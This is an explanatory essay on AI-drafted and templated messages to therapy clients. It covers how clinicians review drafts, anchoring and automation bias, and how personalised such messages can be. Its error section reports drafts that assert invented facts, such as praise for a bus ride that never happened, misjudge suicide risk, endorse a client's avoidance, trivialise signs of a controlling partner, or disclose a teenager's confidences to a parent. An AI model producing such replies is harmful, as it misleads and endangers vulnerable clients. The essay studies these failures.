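# Machine-written and templated messages in therapy: their risks, and whether clients should be told

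## Written messages in therapy and where they come from

Psychotherapy is mostly talk, but much of it also reaches clients in writing. Therapists email between appointments, online services comment on the exercises that clients send in, crisis lines answer by text, and hospitals write to people who have recently gone home. Some of these messages have always been templates, which a service writes once and sends to many people. Since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, therapists and services have also been able to use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write new text in reply to an instruction. These programs can write a message to fit a particular client, and the message may show no sign that a program wrote it. This raises the questions of what a client may lose when no person chose the words, and whether the therapist or service should tell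 the client.

### Where clients get written messages

In ordinary therapy, written messages supplement sessions. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, surveyed 766 psychotherapy providers in 30 countries, and 81% worked mostly in person. Therapists in that setting email clients they already know to move an appointment, send a worksheet or check on them after a hard session.

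On text-based therapy platforms, client and therapist conduct the treatment by exchanging messages through an app, sometimes live and sometimes hours or days apart, and they may never meet. In guided online therapy, messages are only part of the treatment. The client works through a structured internet programme, usually of cognitive behavioural therapy (a treatment that works on habits of thought and behaviour), and a therapist responds in writing to the client's exercises. Many clients have trouble with the same parts of a module, so the therapist writes much the same advice repeatedly.

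On text and chat crisis lines, a counsellor, often a trained volunteer, writes to a stranger who may be in danger. On peer support forums and apps, members with less training write to each other, usually about less urgent problems. In a much-criticised experiment on one of these services, Koko, some of the replies came from a language model. After a suicidal crisis, some hospitals send caring contacts, which are short supportive letters, cards or texts that ask nothing of the recipient and often have the same wording for everybody. Hospitals also send more formal letters, and *Identity Threat as a Barrier to NHS Psychology Professionals’ Adoption*, a study of psychology staff in Britain's National Health Service, notes that health services have already used AI to create discharge summaries and clinic letters.

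Clients have more to judge a message by in some settings than in others. Someone who has seen the same therapist for three years can compare an email with how they remember the therapist talking, while a person texting a crisis line has only the text of the messages.

### The range of origins

The origin of a message is who or what composed its wording, which may differ from who sent it. In an invented example, a client named Ana panics on buses. She and her therapist, Ruth, agree that she will try a short ride alone before their next session, on Tuesday, but Ana misses the session. Ruth thinks for a minute and types: "I was sorry not to see you on Tuesday. How did the bus ride go? Your usual time is free next week."

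That message is written from scratch. If Ruth's clinic had used a template, a text written in advance for anyone who misses an appointment, Ana would have read: "We were sorry not to see you at your appointment. Your usual time is free next week." It doesn't mention the bus, because everyone gets the same text. A template with insertions includes some of the detail: "Dear Ana, we were sorry not to see you on Tuesday. Ruth has kept your usual time free next week." Software copied the name, the day and the therapist from the booking system, so the message looks more personal even though nobody had to think about Ana to produce it.

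Suppose Ruth opens a language model and types "client missed Tuesday, was going to try the bus alone, short and warm". It might reply, "Hi Ana, I missed you on Tuesday. Taking the bus on your own was a big step, and I'm proud of you for doing it. Your usual time is free next week." This is an AI draft, a generated message that a person can edit, approve or reject. Ruth doesn't know whether Ana took the bus. She could edit the draft to remove the praise and put her question back. If she approves it unchanged, Ana may be congratulated for a trip she didn't take, perhaps on a day when she is ashamed of having stayed at home.

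In the last case, nobody reads the message before the client does. The booking system records the absence, passes it to the model and sends whatever comes back. Appointment reminders were sent automatically before language models existed, but they have fixed wording that somebody once checked.

In practice, a single message can have more than one of these origins. The public broadcaster KPBS (2025) described a psychologist, Winkelspecht, who uses AI to create templates for letters to schools and pediatricians and can still edit each letter. Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 American therapists for *Psychotherapists’ Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*. One of them had used ChatGPT to translate a breathing exercise into Spanish for a client, so the Spanish text was machine-written even though its content came from a person.

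### How a language model drafts a reply, and why a service would want one

A developer first trains a language model on an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. After many rounds of this, the developer trains the model further on sample answers and people's ratings of its output, which teaches it to follow instructions in a polite tone.

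A model drafts a message using the same guessing process. It takes in the instruction and anything else the therapist provides, such as the client's last message. It then calculates how likely each possible next word is, adds one of the likelier ones to the text, and repeats this until the message is complete. Because the choice of word is partly random, the same instruction can produce two different drafts. In an article from the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy (BACP), the supervisor and trainer Richard Miller says chatbots cannot truly know a client but can "make predictions on what to say next". Earlier mental health chatbots used set responses, according to the same article.

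This explains the mistake about the bus. Warm messages about a brave plan often go on to praise the person for carrying it out, so praise was likely to follow, and nothing in the instruction ruled it out. Johnson, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 clinicians for *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* and heard that AI-written session notes could similarly add, omit or distort important details. A therapist can make such errors rarer by supplying more context, such as earlier messages or case notes, but this puts more of the client's confidential material into the system.

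Services put up with these faults because they are short of staff. Johnson and colleagues cite World Health Organization figures that more than a billion people live with mental health conditions, and that in some countries up to 90% of those with severe conditions receive no care. Rich countries have shortages too. In BACP's *Year of impact 2025 to 2026*, 36% of therapists said demand exceeded their capacity, so they kept a waiting list or referred clients elsewhere. Services can hope to save time on each reply. Suppose a therapist in a guided online programme answers 30 clients a week and spends ten minutes on each, or five hours in total. If drafts cut each reply to six minutes, the therapist saves two hours, enough to take on 20 more clients at the new pace.

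It is less clear how much time drafts save. Most of the evidence comes from general medicine, where doctors answer patients through an online portal. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. In the live pilots, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them before sending. The drafts were also longer than the clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, yet many clinicians felt less burdened, perhaps because correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even when it takes as long. The live pilots mostly used GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, so drafts may now need less editing. But a therapist's reply depends more on the history between two people than an answer about a prescription does, so drafts for therapists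 may need more editing than those in the pilots.

### The therapeutic alliance

Therapists who object to AI in their work mostly cite their relationship with the client. In *Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) analysed the comments that 354 of 766 surveyed professionals added to their answers. The most prominent theme was that this relationship is the core of the treatment and that no program can replace it.

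Researchers call this the therapeutic alliance. Kuang and colleagues give the usual definition, in which the client and therapist agree on the goals of therapy, agree on the tasks that will get the client there, and share an emotional bond. For Ana, the goal might be getting to work without fear, the task is the bus ride, and the bond is her confidence that Ruth is on her side. Ruth's three sentences address all three, but the clinic's template leaves out the task and the unedited draft gets it wrong.

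The alliance is one of the best-studied predictors of how therapy turns out, and the link is dependable and moderate in size. *Psychotherapy Works* reports the standard estimate, from a 2018 synthesis by Christoph Flückiger and colleagues of 295 studies covering more than 30,000 therapies, both face-to-face and over the internet. Most of the studies measured the alliance once during therapy. The synthesis found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and the outcome at the end, which means about 8% of the variation in outcomes is associated with the alliance. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 in every 100 clients with a better-than-average alliance also have a better-than-average outcome, compared with 41 in 100 of the other clients.

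A correlation alone cannot show which way the influence runs, because clients who are already improving may like their therapists more. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, a trial of a training course for therapists, describes the long debate over this and cites a meta-analysis in which alliance and symptom relief each predicted the other early in treatment. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* adds that this pattern appears within individual patients over the first seven sessions. It also cites evidence that differences between therapists matter more than differences between one therapist's patients, which suggests that the alliance depends partly on the therapist and not only on having agreeable clients.

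Saxler, Schindler and colleagues (2024), in *Therapeutic alliance in individual adult psychotherapy*, call the alliance a robust predictor of outcome in both online and face-to-face therapy, though the 48 questionnaires in their review reflect many versions of the concept. When therapist and client communicate only in writing, the alliance depends entirely on their messages. The 295 studies predate AI drafts, so they give a reason to care about anything that weakens the bond but no evidence on whether generated messages do.

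### How many therapists use AI, and for what

Therapists' use of AI has grown quickly. In a 2024 BACP survey, 11.6% of practitioners had used AI in their work. According to KPBS, the American Psychological Association's practitioner survey found that 29% of psychologists had used it in 2024 and 56% in 2025, with nearly a third using it monthly. In the multicountry survey of early 2026, 54.6% of the 766 professionals had deliberately used generative AI in their psychotherapy practice, and most of them used ChatGPT. These samples differ too much to show a single trend, and "have used" includes people who tried AI only once. Regular use is lower. In *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students*, Vernmark and Andersson (2026) found that 30.5% used it at work daily or weekly, mostly to look things up, and that more than a third never had.

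None of these totals measures how many clients receive AI-written messages. Much of the use is note-taking, often with a "scribe", a program that records a session and writes it up. Errors in these notes can do harm too, but the notes go into the client's file, whereas clients read what they are sent as a personal message from the therapist.

Few surveys separate AI use for notes from AI use for messages to clients. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025) comes closest, with separate figures for notes and emails from 528 American psychologists. The American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), based on more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada, gives one figure for notes and another for "administrative tasks". The table gives shares of all respondents, including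 those who do not use AI.

| Survey | AI for session notes | AI for messages |
|---|---|---|
| Blease and colleagues, 30 countries | 17% | not among the listed purposes |
| National Register of Health Service Psychologists, United States | 18% | 14% generate emails, recipients not stated |
| American Psychiatric Association, United States and Canada | 20% | no separate figure (12% "administrative tasks") |
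| Johnson and colleagues, Australia | 51% transcribe sessions at least weekly | 27% "chat directly with a client" at least weekly |

The Australian figures are much higher than the others. Johnson and colleagues recruited their 278 respondents partly through social media and universities, with a prize draw, and the average age was under 36. Their most relevant item is also ambiguous, since "chat directly with a client" could mean that the clinician uses AI to write to the client or that the client talks to the AI. Their main finding, that 33% use AI daily in "client-facing" tasks, is even less useful here because it counts transcription and translation.

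In the multicountry survey, Blease and colleagues listed "communication with colleagues" as a purpose, which 16.5% of the AI users chose, but offered no equivalent for clients. A therapist who drafts client emails with ChatGPT could have ticked administrative tasks or "other", where "text production" was among the main answers. The 14% in the American table row is only an upper limit for client emails, because some of those emails surely went to insurers and colleagues. At least 26 of the 72 psychologists behind that figure must have generated emails without entering any protected health information, because only 39 AI users in the whole sample entered any and about seven more were unsure. An email that draws on nothing about the client is likely to be routine or general.

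Therapists' views on the limits of AI use leave it unclear whether AI is acceptable for client messages. In the comments that Blease and colleagues analysed, professionals accepted AI for documentation and rejected it for direct therapeutic work, and several thought it acceptable for drafting communications if the material was anonymous. A note to Ana about her missed session is a communication, but because of the bus it is also part of her therapy. Employers seldom settle the matter. Of the 766 professionals, 8% said that their organisation had prohibited AI and 18% that it had encouraged it. Some legislatures have begun to set limits.

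Most users keep some control over the output. Kuang and colleagues found that therapists trusted AI as long as they could steer it, check its text and delete what they disliked. In the National Register's survey, 96.6% of AI users reported that they "review or edit" generated content before official use. That phrase covers both psychologists who rewrite the draft and those who read it and send it unchanged, and the figure is self-reported.

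## Authorship and responsibility: whose message is it?

In the National Register's survey, nearly all the psychologists who used AI reported that they review or edit what it produces. That review does not settle the question of authorship. If Ruth reads and approves a message the model drafted for Ana, it can be called hers, much as a letter is a manager's own even though a secretary drafted it. But a message can be hers in several senses, and her approval establishes some of them more easily than others.

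### Four things that "the therapist wrote it" can mean

When Ruth types her three sentences to Ana, she does four things. She composes the message by choosing the words. She means it, because she is sorry that Ana missed the session and wants to hear about the bus. She puts effort into it by thinking about Ana in particular for about a minute. And she is responsible for it, so if the usual time isn't free, she has to apologise and find another. People rarely need to distinguish these four things because they occur together in an ordinary email, but some of them occur separately in the five messages below.

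| Message | Who composed it | Does the sender mean it? | Sender's effort for this client | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting card signed by the therapist | a card company's writer | yes, if she chose it for its words | choosing and signing | the therapist |
| Clinic's form letter | a member of staff, once, for everyone | nobody need have this client in mind | none | the clinic |
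| Sentence suggested by a supervisor | the supervisor | yes, if she agrees with it | discussing the case | the therapist, partly the supervisor |
| AI draft, rewritten | the model and the therapist | yes | reading and rewriting | the therapist |
| AI draft, sent after a glance | the model | uncertain | a few seconds | the therapist |

A sender can mean words she did not write. If Ruth picks a sympathy card because its verse fits what she feels, nobody would call her insincere. The client can also see that a company printed the verse, whereas an AI draft may show no sign of its origin, which bears on whether the message deceives. By contrast, the form letter's "We were sorry not to see you" expresses regret, but software sent it and no member of staff felt any. Most clients probably read the phrase as politeness. The clinic is still responsible for the letter's facts, such as the free appointment.

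The best precedent for AI drafting is a supervisor suggesting wording to a trainee. Suppose a trainee describes a client who has gone quiet, and the supervisor suggests writing, "I wonder if last week felt like too much." The trainee agrees and sends it. This is ordinary good practice, and it would be odd to say that the message isn't from the trainee. But the supervisor had heard about the client and thought about him before suggesting the words. When a therapist sends an AI draft after a glance, it is possible that nobody has thought about the client.

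Therapists do not necessarily mean every word they type themselves. A therapist who has ended every email for ten years with "be gentle with yourself" may no longer mean anything by it, despite typing it each time.

What it takes to mean a sentence depends partly on what the sentence does. "I'm proud of you" expresses an attitude, and "I'll keep your time free" makes a promise. Philosophers of language call these speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, under shared rules about what the words commit the speaker to. In *The Artificial Third*, a paper on generative AI in psychotherapy, Haber, Levkovich and colleagues (2024) draw on this tradition and on Wittgenstein's later work to argue that AI's grasp of language is limited because it has no grounding in the social and normative side of language use. A model cannot keep a Tuesday slot free for Ana, and it has no relationship with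 her that would let it be proud of her. So if anyone means what is in an AI draft, it is the person who sends it, and whether she does depends on what she was thinking when she approved it.

The last column of the table barely changes from row to row. Discussing doctors' use of AI drafts in *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) note that licensed practitioners, not AI systems, are accountable for medical guidance. A therapist can therefore be accountable for a message she hardly read. The client can see from her name whom to complain to, and a regulator can see who is responsible, though what the law requires of a reviewer is a separate matter. Neither can tell from her name whether she meant the message or gave the client any thought.

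### The argument from approval

The case for treating an approved draft as the therapist's own message can be put in three premises and a conclusion.

1. People can make words their own without composing them.
2. They do so when they understand the words, agree that this is what they want to say to this client, and are free to change them.
3. A therapist who reviews and approves a draft meets those conditions.
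4. So an approved draft is the therapist's own message.

The first premise is hard to reject, because without it neither the supervisor's sentence nor a phrase learned from a textbook would be the trainee's. Still, some people who work with drafts feel uneasy. In *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) studied a WhatsApp crisis line in India where counsellors can ask an AI "copilot" for a draft, then edit it, send it or discard it. Worries about authenticity came up in 90% of their 20 interviews. One counsellor said, "They're still not my sentences," and was unsure of having been completely authentic with clients. If the worry is about who composed the words, the first premise resolves it. But it may instead come from having sent sentences without quite agreeing with them, which would be a problem for the later premises.

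The second premise requires agreement, which is more than not objecting. Sharma and colleagues had nine eye surgeons in India answer common questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by editing drafts from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One draft told the patient to wait a week before washing their hair. The surgeon would have said two weeks, and he understood the sentence and could have changed it, but he left it in because it was "not completely wrong". Ruth could likewise leave in "I'm proud of you" without agreeing with it, if she thinks it is too much praise too early but not bad enough to delete.

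The conclusion is also weaker than it appears. If all three premises hold, Ruth means the message and is responsible for it. But she still hasn't written it, and approving it doesn't replace the minute of thought she skipped. A client who treasures such a note because she believes her therapist sat down and thought about her is mistaken, however sincerely the therapist approved the wording.

That may not matter much for a routine note, so the argument depends mostly on the third premise, that the review is real. Therapists rely heavily on this premise. Those whom Kuang and colleagues interviewed trusted AI largely because they trusted their own control of it. One said, "I trust myself to be a good prompter." The crisis line in India relies on the same idea, since its copilot is designed to leave the decision on every message to a counsellor. How far reviewers deserve this confidence is an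 empirical question.

### Where a draft can steer its reviewer

In a full review, the therapist reads the client's message, reads the draft, compares the two, edits the draft and sends it. The draft can influence her judgement at each step, even though her judgement is meant to check the draft. Psychologists call this "anchoring", the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement.

Suppose Ana writes back: "Sorry about Tuesday. I just couldn't face it. I'm tired of trying, honestly." The model drafts: "No need to apologise, Ana! Rest matters too. Would the same time next week suit you?" Ana may be tired of trying buses, or of trying at all. Ruth may well pause over the last sentence if she reads Ana's message on its own, but she may not if she reads it beside a friendly reply that already treats it as ordinary tiredness.

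It matters whether a counsellor sees the client's words or the machine's draft first. On a crisis line in India, the counsellor decides when to ask for a draft, so she has usually read some of the conversation by then. Other systems prepare drafts in advance. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system that generated a draft for every incoming patient message, including the 80% that never received a reply. AI can also interpret the client's words for the counsellor. CAIA, a support system for counsellors who answer clients by email, extracts information and offers interpretations. In the field test reported in *CAIA in Practice* (2026), counsellors used the interpretive functions most.

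The second step is reading the draft, which is usually well written. In one experiment covered by *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, 49 health professionals rated replies by doctors and by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model's replies scored higher for empathy and readability, and accuracy scores did not differ significantly. Good prose usually suggests that the writer has thought the matter through, but a model's prose is smooth whether or not the content is right. A polished alternative can also make people doubt themselves. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a trial with more than 90 novice counsellors, one participant who saw the AI's version of a reply said, "I questioned myself since the AI's were more well-rounded."

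In the third step, the therapist needs something to compare the draft with. She can check a session note against her memory of the session, and this can work very well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But she can check a reply to a client only against the answer she would have given, which she may not have worked out yet. If she hasn't, she can still spot a false statement in the draft, but she will struggle to notice what is missing. The same review lists omissions as especially hard to catch even in notes. The model's reply to Ana, for example, contains no false statements but doesn't ask what Ana meant.

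*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error as automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system. A clinician makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission when she fails to act because the system did not prompt her.

Editing, the fourth step, takes effort, which gives reviewers a reason to find the draft good enough. The eye surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and about 28 seconds when they started from a draft. But they edited only 34 of 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, almost as long as writing from scratch. Nearly all the time they saved came from drafts they left alone. From these averages, the untouched drafts took about 21 seconds each, not much longer than it takes to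 read the question and a 60-word answer once. One surgeon complained of a "maze of information" in the drafts. Another found it hard to fit a new sentence into text more polished than his own. Three did one of their sessions on a phone, where deleting a long passage is a nuisance, and many therapists also answer clients on their phones.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) offers similar evidence on a larger scale. It compared AI replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors, and concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting drafts than writing replies themselves. If a service gives its therapists drafts to save time, most of the saving will come when they don't edit them.

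### How well reviewers catch errors

Most experiments on reviewers, like the studies of time savings, come from general medicine, and some of the experiments are about visit notes rather than replies to patients.

The clearest and oldest evidence of anchoring comes from *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), in which six cancer specialists answered invented patient messages, first unaided and later by editing drafts that GPT-4 had written. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The edited replies were also much closer in content to the drafts than to the unaided replies. The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies but told patients less often to come in and be seen. When the doctors edited drafts, their agreement on what a reply should contain rose from barely above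 chance (a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement) to 0.52.

If the doctors had used the drafts only to phrase their own assessments, the content of their replies should not have changed so much. Chen and colleagues allow some room for a more charitable reading. The doctors may have welcomed useful information that they had no time to type, and replies that vary less between doctors are fairer to patients. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctors judged that a draft would pose a risk of severe harm if left unedited, and in one rating a risk of death. Newer models would probably do better than the 2023 version of GPT-4.

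Other studies tested whether reviewers remove errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed them and the least experienced left them in, but one error is too few to estimate how often reviewers miss them. In another simulation, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 consultations, and the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). Doctors who could not see the AI's suggestion made the same mistake in 40% of comparable cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the apparent deference to the AI is therefore error that would have occurred without it.

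Reviewers can also check drafts well. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising doctors checked messages to patients drafted after simulated consultations, some by an AI system and some by human clinicians. They accepted 93.3% of the AI's messages, with or without edits. In 55% of cases they saw no clinically significant reason to change the AI's message, compared with 58.3% for messages from other doctors and 45% for those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Invented details were equally common in AI and human work, and the supervisors consistently corrected them. Approving a draft unchanged therefore doesn't prove carelessness, since good supervisors often do the same with colleagues' work. But supervision was these doctors' task, whereas a therapist may be approving drafts while clearing her inbox between sessions.

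Clinicians also review drafts by choosing not to use them, and in live use they leave most unused. In the New York health system, they used 19.4% of the drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 drafts at Stanford, of which clinicians had used 132. An AI checker counted 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one, so clinicians were sorting good drafts from bad. They were best at discarding drafts with conspicuous failures, such as a reply that did not answer the question, the wrong patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting. A few kinds of less obvious error, such as a missed need for urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. It is plausible that clinicians are worse at catching these errors, but the evidence is weak. The difference was about one percentage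 point, or one or two of the 132 used drafts, the checker was fallible, and clinicians may have corrected some drafts before sending them.

Clinicians who use a draft tend to keep most of it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of a hospital that works in a language other than English, found that those who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of its wording. But the amount of editing varies widely. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, the average share of an AI-written note that a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Doctors at both extremes can be following a clinic's rule that staff must review every draft, so a client can learn little from the rule alone about how much of a message her clinician wrote.

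Some clinicians admit that they don't closely read everything AI writes for them. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, where 56 people used generative AI at least weekly to write documents such as discharge letters. On average, these users said they checked 70% of its output line by line. Almost two thirds had met an error that could have affected a patient's care. Those who trusted the AI more checked less of its work, though the correlation was modest. It is therefore hard to predict whether fewer mistakes would slip through with better models, which make fewer mistakes but also earn more trust, so clinicians may check their work less carefully. By contrast, the counsellors who tried CAIA quickly lost trust in it once they saw errors.

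Sometimes a therapist cannot review the text at all. One doctor in *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* assumed that AI notes were accurate even for visits held in languages the doctor did not speak. The therapist who had ChatGPT translate a breathing exercise into Spanish could check the translation only as far as her own or a colleague's Spanish allowed. If neither of them knows Spanish, the third premise of the approval argument fails completely, although the therapist is still responsible for what the client reads.

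The best evidence from counselling comes from the crisis line in India. Over seven months, 108 counsellors sent 94,209 messages while using the copilot, and they substantially reworked the draft in 27,778 cases, or 29.5%. In the rest, they either rejected the draft or changed almost nothing. The published figures do not separate the two, so the share of messages sent more or less as the model wrote them could be anywhere up to 70.5%, though Pham and colleagues write that counsellors frequently accepted the suggestions.

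The substantial edits look like real review. In 55% of them the counsellor removed a question, and in about a third the counsellor removed an expression of empathy. When the researchers watched live chats, some counsellors cut or softened early questions to build rapport and let the client lead. Drafts also helped some counsellors see more in a conversation. One said the copilot had detected the absence of a client's husband, which changed the counsellor's whole view of the case. The approval argument is strong for messages like these.

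A counsellor's authorship is less secure for messages sent under pressure. In 85% of the interviews, counsellors said cognitive overload prompted them to use the copilot, for instance when they had several chats open at once. They were therefore asking for drafts when they had the least attention left to check them. Some also reported that the copilot became less accurate when they were handling several cases.

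A service could reduce the anchoring by reversing the order. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the doctor could write the text and the model then tidy up the grammar. Ruth would type "sorry you weren't here, how was the bus, same time free next week" and let the model turn it into sentences. The model might still add praise that she never typed, but she would have formed her own answer first and could check the output against it. This saves less time than approving a finished draft, because the therapist still has to decide what to say.

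### What goes wrong in drafts for people in distress

How much a weak review matters depends on what the drafts get wrong. At Stanford, the AI checker flagged at least one error in 307 of the 1,570 drafts, or about 20%. The true share was probably higher, because in a sample of 100 drafts, a physician found errors in 57 and the checker in only 36. Many of these errors were minor, and all concerned general medicine.

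Misjudged urgency is the error that matters most for mental health, and it appears in several of these studies. In the cancer experiment, most of the harmful drafts misjudged or misstated how serious the situation was, and wrong medical facts played a smaller part. Counsellors on the Indian crisis line disagreed about how the copilot handled risk. Two thirds (67.9%) agreed that it helps to keep clients safe. However, 19.6% named suicide or self-harm cases as where it helped most, while 14.3% named them as where it helped least. Some wrote that it was of limited use in detecting suicidal thoughts, or less accurate at the stepwise questions counsellors use to assess how much danger a client is in. These are the opinions of 56 people, not error rates. Experience seemed to matter, as 45% of counsellors with less than six months on the line endorsed the copilot's safety role, compared with 75%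 or more in each of the more experienced groups. One newer counsellor preferred to write unaided in high-risk cases and give the client full attention.

Another danger is a draft that goes along with the client. *MHSafeEval* (2026) classifies harmful replies by AI counsellors according to whether the counsellor starts the harm, incites the client to it, helps with something harmful the client has proposed, or endorses or trivialises it. Its examples include agreeing with a client's negative statements. If Ana wrote that buses were obviously not for her and she should stop pretending, a draft might answer, "It makes complete sense to listen to yourself and step back." A reader in a hurry would see a kind, validating message, but avoidance has fed Ana's panic, and the reply would undo the plan she and Ruth had made.

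Trivialising a client's concern can be just as easy to miss. In one of *MHSafeEval*'s sample dialogues, a client says that their partner, who already reads their messages, has started checking their location too. The AI counsellor replies, "We've talked about this a few times now." The reply brushes aside what could be a sign of a controlling and possibly dangerous partner, though it isn't rude and may be accurate. A reviewer who checks the draft only for false statements would let it through.

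Stigma and invented facts seem to be rarer or easier to catch, at least in medicine. The Stanford physician found biased or stigmatising content in two of the 100 sampled drafts. The supervising doctors in the oversight experiment reliably corrected errors like invented facts, and five of six emergency doctors removed the imaginary splint. They could catch these errors because they knew, or could look up, what had happened. Ruth can't look up the bus ride, so she can remove the congratulations only if she notices that the draft asserts something she has no grounds for.

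A draft can also answer the wrong person. One test in the systematic review of drafted replies used messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, where a parent sometimes does the writing. When the writer was not the patient, GPT-4 recognised this in 76% of cases. In medicine the mistake may be no worse than an awkward greeting, but in therapy a reply meant for a teenager could tell a parent something the teenager said in confidence. The model disclosed unrequested confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases in that test, though a service that handles thousands of such messages would still have some disclosures.

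Finally, a draft can be correct but come too early. Counsellors on the crisis line complained that the copilot suggested coping techniques before the client had had room to talk. This may be the most common fault in this setting, and the edits partly support that, since many of them removed or softened questions. It rarely puts anyone in danger, but a counsellor who sends such a draft unchanged has let the model set the pace of the conversation.

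### Whether drafting costs therapists their skill

Reviewing a message well takes the same skill as writing one well, so if counsellors lost that skill by relying on machine drafts, their reviews would become less reliable over time. Counsellors on the crisis line raised this worry, mainly in interviews. One said that relying on the copilot would leave them without the skills they needed when they had to move to phone calls, where there is no draft. Another refused to use it because they wanted to learn the work properly.

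In the survey, however, 69.6% agreed that the copilot had improved their skills and only 7.1% disagreed. The least experienced counsellors were the most positive, with an average agreement of 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.57 among those with more than three years on the line. These are counsellors' impressions of their own learning, and beginners may feel that they are improving because the messages they send are improving. Pham and colleagues cite earlier work at the same line in which counsellors with the copilot did better on 23 measures of quality, but that comparison doesn't show how well the same counsellors would write without it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the unaided replies of counsellors who had drafted with AI for some months with those of colleagues who had never used it.

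## Personalisation: what standard and generated wording loses

A therapist who knows the facts can remove a false sentence from a draft, but an accurate, kind and well-written message can still read as though anybody could have received it. Services try to prevent this by personalising their messages. Personalisation covers several practices, and templates and language models are much better at some of them than at others.

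### Three ways to personalise a message

A writer personalises a message by fitting it to its reader. She can insert details such as the client's name or the day of an appointment, respond to what the client has just said, and draw on their shared history, including things the client hasn't mentioned this time.

Suppose Ana tries the bus and writes to Ruth: "I did the bus on Thursday. Got off after two stops because it filled up. My sister said at least I tried, which made it worse." A reply that only inserts details might read: "Hi Ana, well done for taking the bus on Thursday! Setbacks are a normal part of facing a fear, and what matters is that you tried. Keep practising and be kind to yourself."

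This reply includes Ana's name, the bus and the day, but it praises her for trying just after she wrote that such praise made her feel worse. Ruth could change "bus" to "lift" and send it to another client.

A reply could respond to Ana without using her name or the day: "Two stops while it was filling up sounds frightening. What was it about 'at least I tried' that made it worse?" This reply only makes sense as an answer to her message. If Ruth also drew on their shared history, she might write: "Isn't that what your dad used to say about your exams? In September you couldn't even wait at the stop, so I don't see two stops the way he would." Ana's message doesn't mention her father or September.

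Templates can insert much more than a name and a day. In the trial described in *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, some people whose online test suggested depression received automated feedback adapted to their symptoms, preferred type of specialist and health insurer. The feedback was adapted using questionnaire answers, so two people who gave the same answers would have read the same text.

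Researchers also use "tailored" for changes to the treatment itself. Johansson, Sjöberg and colleagues (2012), in *Tailored vs. Standardized Internet-Based Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression and Comorbid Symptoms*, tested an online programme tailored to each depressed client's other problems. This changes what the client works on, not how the therapist writes. Text can also be tailored to a group. In *Cultural Relevance and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Techniques* by Demetry, Carlbring and Andersson (2026), AI and a psychologist with a Syrian background each translated two Swedish therapy exercises into Arabic and adapted them to the readers' culture. The 128 Arabic-speaking immigrants and refugees who rated them found the AI versions slightly more culturally relevant in the first round and no different in the second. The psychologist needed four and a half hours,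 so using AI could save work, but every Arabic-speaking client would still get the same exercise.

Unlike older software, a language model could pick up the sister's remark from Ana's message, and a good model might well ask about it. But it can draw on the shared history only if Ruth or the service's software supplies it. Even then, Ruth's notes from the spring may record a critical father but leave out his phrase about exams, because she had no reason to think it would matter. She might remember the phrase as soon as she read Ana's message.

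### The formula in generated replies

Readers often rate AI-written support as more empathic than support written by people. To find out why, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) analysed the replies phrase by phrase in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, and identified ten "tactics" that people use to express empathy in writing. The table lists them with invented examples for Ana, and gives letter codes for the seven that appear in the patterns described below.

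| Tactic | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | voices their own reaction | "I'm so sorry to hear this." |
| Empowerment (E) | praises the person's strength or ability | "You've shown real courage." |
| Validation (V) | treats the feeling as normal or justified | "It makes sense to feel disappointed." |
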